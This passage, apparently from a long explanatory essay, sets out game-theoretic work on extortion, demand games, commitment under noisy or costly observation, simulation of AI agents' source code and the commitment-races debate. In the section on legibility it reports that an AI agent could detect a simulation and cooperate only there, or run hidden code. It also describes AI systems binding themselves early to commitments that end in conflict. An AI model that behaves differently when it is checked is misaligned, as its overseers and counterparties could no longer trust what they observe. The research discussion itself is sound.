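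Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering that the other player has a strategy too. In their simulations with a five-to-one ratio, such a player improved its score in small steps, and the extorter ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 in all ten runs they show. Many more runs gave the same result, but they did not prove that it always happens.

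A player with a *theory of mind* recognizes that the extorter might change its strategy in response, and it can refuse to be extorted. At a ratio of three to one, if the player goes back to constant defection, it loses 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73, so the player may hold out for a better ratio. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

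If the extorter has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing to cooperate only hurts both players. A player that understands this will cooperate, just as a player that blindly tries to raise its own score will. Insight into the extorter is useful only when the extorter is still paying attention. Press and Dyson advise an extorter facing a player with this insight to watch for signs of refusal, and perhaps to lower its ratio. An opponent that knows the extorter may lower its ratio has a reason to refuse.

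If two extorters play each other and both insist on three to one, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both average 1.

### Stubborn types in a population

In a population, a strategy's success depends on how often it meets each of the others. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that several studies had found extortion unsuccessful in evolving populations. It identifies "generous" strategies, from the same mathematical family, that forgive defections and dominate in all but the smallest populations. Extorters may do badly partly because they meet each other more often as they become more common.

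The demand game has the same pattern. In the forum story *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*, adapted from an account by Jessica Taylor, agents meet at random and play for $10. Those that earn more leave more descendants, which behave like their parents. At first, every agent is a best-responder, and two best-responders who meet each write 5. Then some "9-bots" arrive, which always write 9. A best-responder recognizes a 9-bot and writes 1, while two 9-bots that meet get nothing.

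If a fraction *p* of the population are best-responders, they average 5*p* + (1 − *p*) dollars and the 9-bots average 9*p*.

| Best-responders | 9-bots | Best-responder's average | 9-bot's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 100% | Very few | $5.00 | $9.00 |
| 50% | 50% | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| 20% | 80% | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| 10% | 90% | $1.40 | $0.90 |

The 9-bots spread until they make up 80 percent of the population. Above that share, they meet each other so often that best-responders earn more, so the population settles at 80 percent. Everyone then averages $1.80, compared with $5 before the 9-bots came. A population of only 9-bots would earn nothing.

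This result assumes that nobody refuses. Suppose some agents are firm and write 5 even against a 9. While 9-bots are rare, a 9-bot averages $9 times the share of best-responders, and everyone else averages about $5. The 9-bots can therefore spread only if best-responders make up more than 5/9 of the population, so a 4/9 share of firm agents is enough to stop them from spreading. One reader of the story pointed out that if there are no best-responders, the 9-bots earn nothing and die out.

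Firm agents protect everyone from 9-bots, but each gives up a dollar every time it meets one. Best-responders collect that dollar and enjoy the same protection, so they have more descendants than firm agents as long as any 9-bots remain. If best-responders come to make up more than 5/9 of the population, the 9-bots can spread again.

### An agent that makes demands of some and yields to others

The story's heroine, Funk-tunul, is born a best-responder in the population with 80 percent 9-bots. She begins to announce a 9 whenever she meets a best-responder, who then writes 1, but she still writes 1 against 9-bots. She averages 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8, or $2.60, 44 percent more than the $1.80 everyone else earns. If she had refused the 9-bots, she would have earned $1.80 too. Her descendants write 5 with each other and still demand 9 from best-responders.

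Once her descendants are numerous enough, they consider refusing the 9-bots. Suppose the descendants make up 10 percent of the population, best-responders 18 percent and 9-bots 72 percent.

| Policy of Funk-tunul's descendants toward 9-bots | Descendants' average | 9-bots' average | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | $2.84 | $2.52 | 1.13 |
| Refuse | $2.12 | $1.62 | 1.31 |

Refusing makes the descendants poorer, but it hurts the 9-bots more, so the descendants gain on the 9-bots faster. If the other two types stay in the proportion of one to four, refusal gives the better ratio once the descendants pass about 7 percent of the population. The story's author admitted in a note that the passage on this decision was "handwaving". A commenter worked out that refusal can make sense when agents meet at random, if they care about their share of the future population rather than their payoff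 in one generation. Each descendant would still earn more by quietly yielding while the others refused, so the policy depends on their deciding together.

Other readers doubted that the story shows one decision theory is superior, even though its names play on causal and functional decision theory. Funk-tunul gains because she announces her number before the other agent chooses. One reader pointed out that any clever best-responder would also try to announce first, so best-responders would not have settled on 5 with each other. Another asked how best-responders can tell their opponent's type, and what stops them from hiding their own. A third suggested that agents trying to maximize their descendants would develop a norm against feeding 9-bots, whatever their decision theory.

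Larger computer tournaments suggest that recognizing opponents can be valuable. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, ran 164 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other in pairs and measured how likely each was to take over a population in which successful players reproduce and replace others. Strategies with long memories and sophisticated behavior did better than many that do well in a contest between two players. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a series of moves by which players identify their own kind. So memory can help a player treat different opponents differently, even though it cannot improve the player's terms with a fixed extorter.

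*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* also reports success with slightly longer memory. Its learning programs found a strategy that remembers two rounds and reciprocates the opponent's behavior. The strategy beat a wide range of others one-on-one, came to dominate evolving populations, and increased cooperation. In both sets of experiments, the results depend on which rival strategies the researchers included.

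### Wei Dai's three agents

A puzzle by Wei Dai concerns a population of three agents. Two follow *timeless decision theory*, a forerunner of functional decision theory, so each chooses as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. The third follows causal decision theory. A random pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Everyone knows which types are in the group, but not which type they are facing.

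A timeless agent is equally likely to face the other timeless agent or the causal agent, which defects. Under Press and Dyson's payoffs, if both timeless agents cooperate, each gets 3 against the other and 0 against the causal agent, for an average of 1.5. If both defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate. The causal agent always faces a timeless agent and therefore gets 5. It would get only 3 if it became a timeless agent too.

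Timeless decision theory lets identical reasoners avoid defecting against each other, but this also makes them exploitable in an evolutionary version of the puzzle described by a participant in a forum discussion. A group of timeless agents learns that one member has mutated into a causal agent, but not which one. The timeless agents still cooperate because they are probably facing another timeless agent, so the mutant gains by defecting. It then has good reason not to turn back into a timeless agent or let one make its decisions. Thirteen years after the puzzle appeared on a list of open problems, the participant still considered it unsolved.

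If the mutant's type reproduces according to its payoffs, its spread eventually ends cooperation. When a fraction *t* of the group is timeless agents, they earn 3*t* on average by cooperating and would earn 1 if everyone defected, so they keep cooperating as long as *t* is above one third. At 40 percent, for instance, they average 1.2, while the causal agents average 2.6 and continue to multiply. Once the timeless agents fall below a third, they defect too, and everyone gets 1 instead of the original 3.

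The outcome is different if timeless agents can recognize each other and cooperate only among themselves. They then average 3*t* + (1 − *t*) while causal agents get 1, so even a small group of timeless agents will grow. But a causal agent that learned to imitate the sign they use to recognize each other would again get 5 from every timeless agent it met.

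## Models in which reading is costly, noisy or refused

A commitment changes what another agent does only if that agent reads it. In the payoff tables for single games, the follower always saw the leader's move, without error and at no cost. Economists have found that the leader's advantage can disappear when either assumption is relaxed even slightly, but they disagree about how often this would happen.

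### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated two assumptions that earlier models had made together, that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give a small game close to Bagwell's example. We can read it as a game between two firms that sell the same product. The weaker agent first chooses a large or normal output, and the stronger agent then chooses a small or normal one. As before, the stronger agent's payoff is listed first.

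| | Weaker agent produces a large amount | Weaker agent produces a normal amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent produces a small amount** | 2.40, 4.80 | 3.20, 6.40 |
| **Stronger agent produces a normal amount** | 0.80, 1.60 | 4.80, 3.20 |

If neither agent sees the other's choice, the weaker agent produces the normal amount, because that earns it more whatever the stronger agent does. The stronger agent does the same, and the weaker one earns 3.20. If the stronger agent sees the choice, the weaker agent can produce a large amount instead. The stronger agent then cuts back, because it earns 2.40 by doing so and 0.80 otherwise, and the weaker agent earns 4.80.

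Now suppose the stronger agent sees a signal that is wrong 1 percent of the time. In an equilibrium, each player's expectations about the other are correct, so if the weaker agent always produces a large amount, the stronger agent knows this before any signal arrives. When the signal reads "normal", the stronger agent concludes the signal is wrong and cuts back anyway. The weaker agent could then earn 6.40 by switching to the normal amount, so it would not keep producing a large amount. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, both produce the normal amount. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

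This result depends on the stronger agent already being sure what a message will say, so that it learns nothing from reading it.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if we ignore equilibria in which players randomize. In the game above, one of these works as follows when the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time:

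1. The weaker agent produces a large amount 99 percent of the time and a normal amount 1 percent of the time.
2. If the signal reads "large", the stronger agent cuts back.
3. If the signal reads "normal", it is equally likely that the signal is wrong and that the weaker agent really did produce the normal amount. The stronger agent then expects 2.80 from either reply, and it cuts back 49 percent of the time.
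4. Given these replies, the weaker agent earns 4.78 on average from either output, so it has no reason to change its odds.

The weaker agent thus gets nearly all of the 4.80 it would earn under perfect observation. Even if the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time, the corresponding equilibrium gives it 4.60. Van Damme and Hurkens show that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, and their theory of how players choose among equilibria selects it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that with more players, barring coincidental ties, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives when the noise is small.

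*Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, by Oechssler and Schlag, applies many models of learning and evolution to Bagwell's example to see which equilibrium players would reach. In almost all of the models, play can end with no advantage for the leader, and in many that is the only possible outcome. Huck and Müller's students instead moved toward the outcome in which the leader has an advantage. When the signal was wrong 1 percent of the time, 13 of 20 leaders chose the large amount in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With an error rate of 10 percent, the number rose from 7 to 14. Five rounds is a short time to learn in, but the followers evidently didn't dismiss the signals, though Bagwell's argument implies that they should.

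In the demand game, noise can protect an even split, but it cannot eliminate the demand of 9, because 9 and 1 are already best responses to each other. A stronger agent that is certain of facing a 5 will treat a reading of 9 as an error and write 5, and a weaker agent that expects this will not write 9. But a small doubt can remove this protection. Suppose the weaker agent writes either 5 or 9, and the reading shows the wrong number 1 percent of the time. If the stronger agent initially gives 9 a 4 percent chance, a reading of 9 raises that to about 80 percent. Writing 5 would then earn it about 98 cents on average, so it writes 1 and takes the certain dollar.

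### A follower that has to pay to look

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) studies a follower that can pay to see the leader's move perfectly. Any cost, however small, eliminates the leader's advantage in every equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. A follower that is sure of the leader's move won't pay to see it, so the leader goes back to the move that is best for it when unobserved.

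Randomizing helps here too. Suppose looking costs 0.08 in the two-firm game. The weaker agent produces the normal amount 5 percent of the time, and the stronger agent looks half the time and otherwise cuts back without looking. Looking earns the stronger agent an extra 1.60 when it reveals a normal output, so the average gain is 0.08, exactly the cost of looking. The weaker agent still gets the leader's full payoff of 4.80 on average whichever amount it produces, because a large output always earns 4.80, while a normal one earns 6.40 if the stronger agent doesn't look and 3.20 if it does.

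Not every game has such an equilibrium. Morgan and Vardy (2013) find that in many standard models of competing firms, a small cost of observation gives both sides the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were invisible. But commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes. In Pelosse (2024), *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower chooses how accurate a signal to buy. In one equilibrium, the leader keeps its full advantage and earns more than it would if the follower saw everything for free.

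Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think that economists have made too much of these negative results. The leader's advantage vanishes only if the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do. In practice a follower is nearly always a little unsure of the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so it would put some effort into looking, which leaves room for commitment to work. This is especially true of strangers, so a weaker agent meeting a stronger one for the first time can count on the stronger one being somewhat curious about it.

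### Simulation at a price

Vardy asked what commitment is worth to the leader. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) asks when the same arrangement makes both sides better off. The players are AI agents, and one may be able to use the other's source code to simulate it for a fee. The simulator learns exactly what the other agent will do and plays its best response.

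In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, each side makes $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect and keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares enough source code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the system will do.

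Simulating every time isn't stable, because Bobble would then always cooperate, Alice would save the fee by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would want to defect. In the equilibrium that helps both, Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble defects 7 percent of the time. Defecting gives Bobble a one-in-six chance of $150,000, which is worth $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. For Alice, simulating avoids a 7 percent chance of losing $100,000, an average loss of $7,000, which equals the fee.

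The same arithmetic gives the outcome at other prices:

| Price of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Above $20,000 | Usually or always | Never | $0 | $0 |

As the price of simulation falls, Alice keeps simulating at the same rate, but Bobble becomes more honest. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, there are finitely many critical prices, and between them the simulator's behavior can stay fixed while the simulated player's changes in proportion to the price.

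A low price for simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Alice is sure that Bobble will defect, she won't pay even $1 to confirm it, so walking away remains an equilibrium at any positive price. If someone pays her to simulate, she always does, and Bobble becomes the leader and always cooperates.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, barring certain ties, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players if it reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly and lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both would gain if the simulated player could commit to an action. In other games, simulation can hurt the simulator even if it is free and voluntary. Their example has the same structure as the two-firm game, where the stronger agent's chance to look lets the weaker agent profit from a large output.

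In the demand game, the sign of the price matters. If looking costs a cent, 5 and 5 remains stable, because a stronger agent that expects a 5 has no reason to pay. If looking earns a cent, the stronger agent always looks, and the weaker agent writes 9. (At a price of one cent, 9 and 1 is stable too, so the price only gives the stronger agent a chance of the even split.)

Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One partner then locks the profits behind a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so the other partner doesn't try. But if the other partner could easily simulate the first, they would learn the password and take the money. The first partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business.

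### When the reader sees only the odds

Kovařík and his co-authors had assumed that simulating an agent reveals its exact action, even if the agent randomizes. But if the agent has a source of randomness that nobody else can predict, simulation reveals only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can eliminate the gains from simulation.

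In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each make $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains that amount. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the robot's odds. The deal then unravels:

1. Bob considers a robot that always cooperates. A robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time would earn him more, and Alice would still trust it.
2. He can go down to 85 percent, where Alice's expected profit of $2,000 just covers her fee.
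3. But once Alice has paid the fee, she can't get it back, so she will trust any robot that gives her an expected profit above zero. Bob can therefore go down to about 83.3 percent.
4. At that rate Alice makes nothing by trusting the robot and has lost her fee. She foresees this and doesn't simulate.
5. Nobody is now checking the robot, so Bob would send one that always defects, and Alice walks away.

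When observation is free, a leader that can commit to probabilities for its actions takes nearly all of the gain from trust. Here observation lowers the reader's payoff, and a leader that leaves the reader none of that gain loses its own share too.

Alice can do better if she has a third option, because it limits how much Bob can take. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, which earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects, and the robot can't tell which option she has chosen. Bob now has to keep the cooperation rate at about 88 percent, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust. At 88 percent, full trust earns her nearly $6,000 on average, which is more than the fee. In equilibrium, Bob mostly sends this robot but occasionally sends one that always defects, Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without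 simulating, and both make a profit.

Randomness that the simulator can't predict protects the business partners, however. If the first partner generates the password at random, the simulator learns only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct games in which both sides gain if the simulator can learn the odds of each action, but not if it can learn the exact action.

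### Not looking, and being known not to look

Reading can leave the stronger agent much worse off, so that agent may do better to hide its ability or refuse to use it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer work out what hiding the ability would achieve in another game between two firms.

| | Weaker agent produces a large amount | Weaker agent produces a normal amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stronger agent produces a small amount** | 2, 7 | 4, 10 |
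| **Stronger agent produces a normal amount** | 1, 4 | 6, 6 |

The weaker agent knows only that the stronger one can see its move with probability *p*. If both produce the normal amount, each earns 6. Switching to a large amount earns the weaker agent 7 if the stronger agent sees the switch and cuts back, and 4 if it doesn't, for an average of 4 + 3*p*. This is no better than 6 when *p* is at most 2/3, so the weaker agent has no reason to switch, and the stronger agent earns 6 whether or not it can see. If *p* is 3/4 or more, the weaker agent produces a large amount and the stronger agent earns 2 whether or not it can see, so a reputation for seeing hurts the stronger agent just as much when it can't see.

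So the stronger agent only has to keep the weaker agent's suspicion that it will look low enough, without proving that it can't look. In the demand game, the weaker agent must put the probability of looking no higher than 5/9, because above that it does better by demanding 9.

Hiding becomes difficult if the agent's abilities are well known. In the forum debate on commitment races, one participant suggested that an agent could keep thinking about bargaining in general but avoid thinking about what hostile opponents might commit to until it had adopted a good strategy of its own. Its choice would then not depend on their demands, so they would gain nothing by making those demands early.

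Refusing to read opponents can cost the stronger agent money, though. Suppose it plans to write 5, and 10 percent of its opponents write 9 whatever it does, while the rest write 5. If it read its opponents, it would collect a dollar from each of the stubborn ones, so reading is worth an average of 10 cents a meeting. Opponents know it has this incentive, and those who expect it to read them have a reason to write 9.

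The agent must also avoid working out the demand in other ways. Like Drescher's predictor, it could forecast without a simulation, for example by inferring from its opponent's reputation that the opponent will demand 9. Proof that the agent never opened the opponent's program wouldn't show that it hasn't made this inference.

Another participant in the debate objected to strategies for resisting exploitation on the grounds that an aggressive opponent can reason the same way. The objection also applies to the blindfold. The opponent may fear that learning about other agents' resolve would weaken its bargaining position, so it commits to a high demand and avoids updating on what it later learns about them. If one blindfolded agent has settled on 5 and the other on 9, both get nothing.

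### Contracts published as binding code

A smart contract is a program on a public ledger that holds money and pays it out according to its own rules. If nobody can change those rules, publishing the contract is a commitment that anyone can inspect. Suppose the two players in the demand game must each submit their number through such a contract, and each plays its best response to any contract already on the ledger.

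| Order of publication | First contract | Reply | Stronger agent receives | Weaker agent receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker agent first | "Demand 9" | "Demand 1" | $1 | $9 |
| Stronger agent first | "Demand 5" | "Demand 5" | $5 | $5 |
| Stronger agent first | "Demand 9" | "Demand 1" | $9 | $1 |

Computing power makes no difference to these outcomes. The player who publishes first leads, and a player with little computing power can publish "Demand 9" as easily as one with a lot.

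The order of publication determines who leads only if the second player's contract depends on the first player's. If the stronger agent learns from a simulation that the weaker one will publish "Demand 9" whatever is on the ledger, the stronger agent will publish "Demand 1". The weaker agent then leads in logical time, even if the stronger agent publishes a day earlier.

The players could also use sealed contracts. Each publishes a scrambled version of its contract that it can't later change, and both reveal the originals once the scrambled versions are on the ledger. This proves that neither player read the other's contract before choosing, and it restores the game in which both choose at once, which has many stable outcomes. But it can't prove that the stronger agent didn't simulate the weaker one before sealing its own contract. To rule that out, the weaker agent would have to keep its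 program private or choose its number with randomness that the stronger agent can't predict.

### What legibility requires of the code and its reader

Reading an agent's source code helps only if the agent will run that code. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that an agent's owner could hand over fake code, or change the real code after sharing it. A binding contract prevents both for the terms it contains, but the agent may be able to act outside the contract. For example, Bobble's contract could promise an honest split while a separate program drains the account. Simulation also fails if the agent can distinguish it from the real interaction, because the agent can then cooperate only in the simulation. Kovařík et al. expect this to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable.

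An agent can make its code legible without revealing everything. A business partner, for example, should let others see its rule for sharing profits but not its password, and a company may have trade secrets to protect. The simulated side also has to be willing to show its policy.

A deal like Alice's with Bobble also falls through if reading costs too much. An owner who wants others to trust an agent can simplify its code or pay part of the cost of checking it, while an owner with hostile aims may deliberately make the code hard to read. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues point out that a reader who receives a subsidy may check carelessly and keep some of the money.

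The reader won't look unless it has some doubt about what it will find. It must also trust the reading enough to act against its earlier expectations, and it must be free to change its move. For example, a published refusal to accept less than half has no effect on an opponent that has already committed itself to demanding 9.

Partial legibility can be enough to predict an agent's behavior without simulating it. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Caspar Oesterheld compared programs that can read each other with human organizations. He said people can predict to some extent what the US Congress will do, because it follows many rules and they can ask its members for their views.

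A stronger agent that wants to lead must meet these conditions for a reader with less computing power, so a one-line "Demand 5" works better than a refusal that takes millions of steps to derive.

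## The argument over how a stronger agent should answer a stubborn demand

Publishing "Demand 5" works against opponents who read it before they choose. But some opponents will already have decided to demand 9, and the stronger agent must then choose whether to take the remaining dollar. Taking it is the best response, but a reputation for doing so makes demanding 9 attractive. Decision theorists disagree about whether any rule avoids this problem.

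### A race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent ignores how its options came about, so if an opponent has left it only a bad option and a worse one, it takes the bad one.

Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, which creates a *commitment race* that runs in logical time rather than clock time.

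The winner of such a race may have committed before it had thought much. Worse, both agents may commit without knowing of the other's commitment, as when both drivers in Chicken throw their steering wheels out of the window, or both players in the demand game write 9 and get nothing.

Well-meant commitments can also lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying heavily. One counts as bullying any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

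These can differ. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and Bob has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution is $5 each, because that split maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is $10 for Alice and $5 for Bob, so she gets $6.67 and he gets $3.33. If Alice holds out for $6.67 and Bob for $5, their demands add up to $11.67, more than the $10 available, even though each demand is fair under one of the two solutions.

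Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early makes even intelligent systems choose before they are wise enough to see such a collision coming. As a toddler, a friend of his would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have kept it up, but a program that can alter its own code might be able to bind itself to something just as foolish. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and he supports his case with reasoning and examples, not with observed races between AI systems.

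Some readers thought that raw power would matter more than skill at making demands, since a threat can extract no more than the harm it threatens. That limit helps an agent with little to lose, but not the stronger agent in the demand game, which loses the whole pot if the two demands clash, however fast it computes.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when an opponent appears committed. He had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended being just as suspicious of any theory in which whoever moves first in logical time gets $9, especially if the computationally weaker agent wins as a result.

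His own rule is to accept an unfair demand with a probability low enough that the demand earns slightly less, on average, than a fair one. If 5 is the fair share of 10 and the opponent demands *d*, that probability is just under 5/*d*. In the demand game, the agent accepts by writing 10 − *d* and refuses by writing 5, in which case both sides get nothing.

| Opponent's demand | Chance that the agent accepts | Opponent expects | Agent expects | Average waste |
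| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Certain | $5.00 | $5.00 | None |
| 6 | Just under 5/6 (83%) | Just under $5.00 | About $3.33 | About $1.67 |
| 9 | Just under 5/9 (56%) | Just under $5.00 | About $0.56 | About $4.44 |

An opponent gains nothing by committing earlier against this agent, because the timing doesn't change any of these numbers. The agent also doesn't have to work out whether the demand comes from a bully, someone with an honest but different idea of fairness, or a stone with "9" carved on it.

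The small shortfall below 5/*d* is necessary because at exactly 5/9, a demand of 9 would earn the opponent as much as a demand of 5, so the opponent would have no reason not to try it. The shortfall should also grow with the demand, so that a demand of 9 earns less than a demand of 6.

If a clash is terrible for both sides, the agent can discourage a stubborn demand by refusing it only rarely. Suppose that in a game of Chicken each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2. If the opponent instead commits to going straight and the agent swerves 97 percent of the time, the opponent averages 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03, or 1.85, and would have done better with the coin. The agent averages −3.97, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never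 did.

To use the rule, the agent needs at least a rough idea of what its opponent stands to gain and lose. It also needs random draws that the opponent can't predict, because otherwise the opponent would demand 9 only when the agent was going to accept. A lead in computing power helps here, because the weaker agent can learn the odds from the stronger one's reputation but would have trouble predicting the draw.

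### How many stubborn opponents the rule can stand

Suppose a share *r* of opponents demand $9 whatever the agent does. The rest learn the agent's policy and make the demand that pays them best. They also demand $9 from an agent that always yields, so that agent gets $1 every time. They demand $5 from an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule, and that agent averages 5(1 − *r*) + 5*r*/9 dollars, which is more than $1 whenever *r* is below about 0.9. An agent that refuses every demand above $5 averages 5(1 − *r*) dollars.

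| Share of stubborn opponents | Always yield | Yudkowsky's rule | Always refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.00 | $4.56 | $4.50 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 |
| 80% | $1.00 | $1.44 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 95% | $1.00 | $0.78 | $0.25 |

The shares in this illustration are invented. It assumes that everybody considers 5 fair and that the adaptive opponents learn the agent's policy without error. It also treats *r* as fixed, although the number of stubborn opponents probably depends on how much they gain by being stubborn.

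The last assumption matters most, because the rule is a weak deterrent against an opponent that must pick one demand before it knows whom it will meet. Asking for 5 earns that opponent $5 from everyone. Asking for 9 earns it $9 from agents that yield and, on average, almost $5 from agents that follow the rule, so even a few yielders can make 9 the better demand. If the agents that follow the rule accepted a 9 only half the time, the opponent would average $4.50 from them, and 9 would be the better demand only if more than one agent in nine yielded. If they always refused, the threshold would be five in nine, the same one the 9-bots faced. An agent that refuses as rarely as the rule allows limits its own losses but relies mostly on other agents to discourage stubborn demands.

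### Disagreement about the fair share

The rule takes the fair share as given, but Alice and Bob disagree about it, so some of their money goes to waste even if both follow the rule. Suppose Alice proposes $6.67 for herself. Bob thinks she should get $5, so he accepts just under three quarters of the time, and they lose about a quarter of the pot on average. If Bob proposes $5 each, Alice thinks his share should be $3.33, so she accepts just under two thirds of the time, and they lose about a third. This is far better than a war, and people who expect to meet again have a reason to bring their ideas of fairness closer together.

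Soto pointed out that an opponent can use the same method against the agent, punishing it according to how far its notion of fairness is from the opponent's own. Suppose the opponent thinks that it should get $7 and the agent $3. When the agent asks for $5, the opponent accepts just under 3/5 of the time. The agent then averages a little less than $3 and would do better to ask for $3. Both policies give the other side an incentive to concede, and Soto saw no obvious reason why one should carry more weight than the other.

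Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would each try to be one level more sophisticated than the other. He expected sufficiently smart agents to adopt policies under which neither side gains by outthinking its opponent. If an opponent insisted on the contest anyway, he would refuse anything less than $9 and accept that the opponent would lose out. Soto replied that the agent refusing the offer would lose out too, because it would lose the dollar.

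Soto granted that a superintelligence could follow Yudkowsky's policy, and that most might, but he asked why this was likely. The wish not to reward sophistication is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and agents may not share it. An AI system that believes early on that most others will simulate it and give their best response has good reason to be stubborn instead.

### Opponents that ignore the agent's policy

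In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni examines the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this advice settles bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or if the opponent chooses its policy in response to the agent's, and that neither can be safely assumed.

Capable reasoners often converge on the best method for a problem, but in bargaining the best method depends on the other bargainers. Two AI systems that learned to negotiate against different opponents may have learned different methods. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may start from different beliefs, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts. They may also have to bargain over something important long before they become ideal reasoners.

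As for the other assumption, an opponent can ignore the agent's policy for the same reason that the agent ignores the opponent's demand, which is to avoid being exploited. Demanding $9 then pays on average if the opponent thinks that more than about 56 percent of agents will yield, or more than about 79 percent if a clash would also cost it $10. Both sides regret a clash, but the demand may still have been a good bet given what the opponent believed.

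DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since fewer agents will accept them. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed, even for updateless agents.

Some bad commitments come from oversight, and these are easier to repair. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, it should revise its original beliefs and use them to reconsider its commitment. An agent that had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could then change its commitment to allow for it, but an agent that already knows of the solution and has decided to hold out for more would keep its commitment.

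Kokotajlo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's reply. He thinks agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations well, but he is less confident about the AI systems people will actually build. He suggested giving an agent a built-in sense of when someone is exploiting it and having it refuse any such deal. The agent's safety would then depend on how well it recognizes exploitation, and an opponent that could simulate the agent might search for an exploitative deal it fails to recognize.

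Wei Dai was more doubtful. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and he and others had got stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to extend that reasoning to a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai found it just as plausible that agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have.

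*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued more confidently that an agent can simply choose a reasonable commitment before it simulates anyone else. Within a few days, its author noticed that the agent would gain by adding an exception and yielding to any opponent that became immovable before it could have known about the exception. Such opponents can't have been responding to the exception, so adding it seems to do no harm. But if agents generally add it, opponents benefit from becoming immovable before they can learn of it, and the race may start again.

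A commenter replied that refusing an immovable opponent penalizes the earlier decision to become immovable. If many bargainers made themselves immovable, others would grow suspicious of every immovable opponent and stop giving in. The post's author thought this might be the better argument, but was no longer sure that races would end fairly.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

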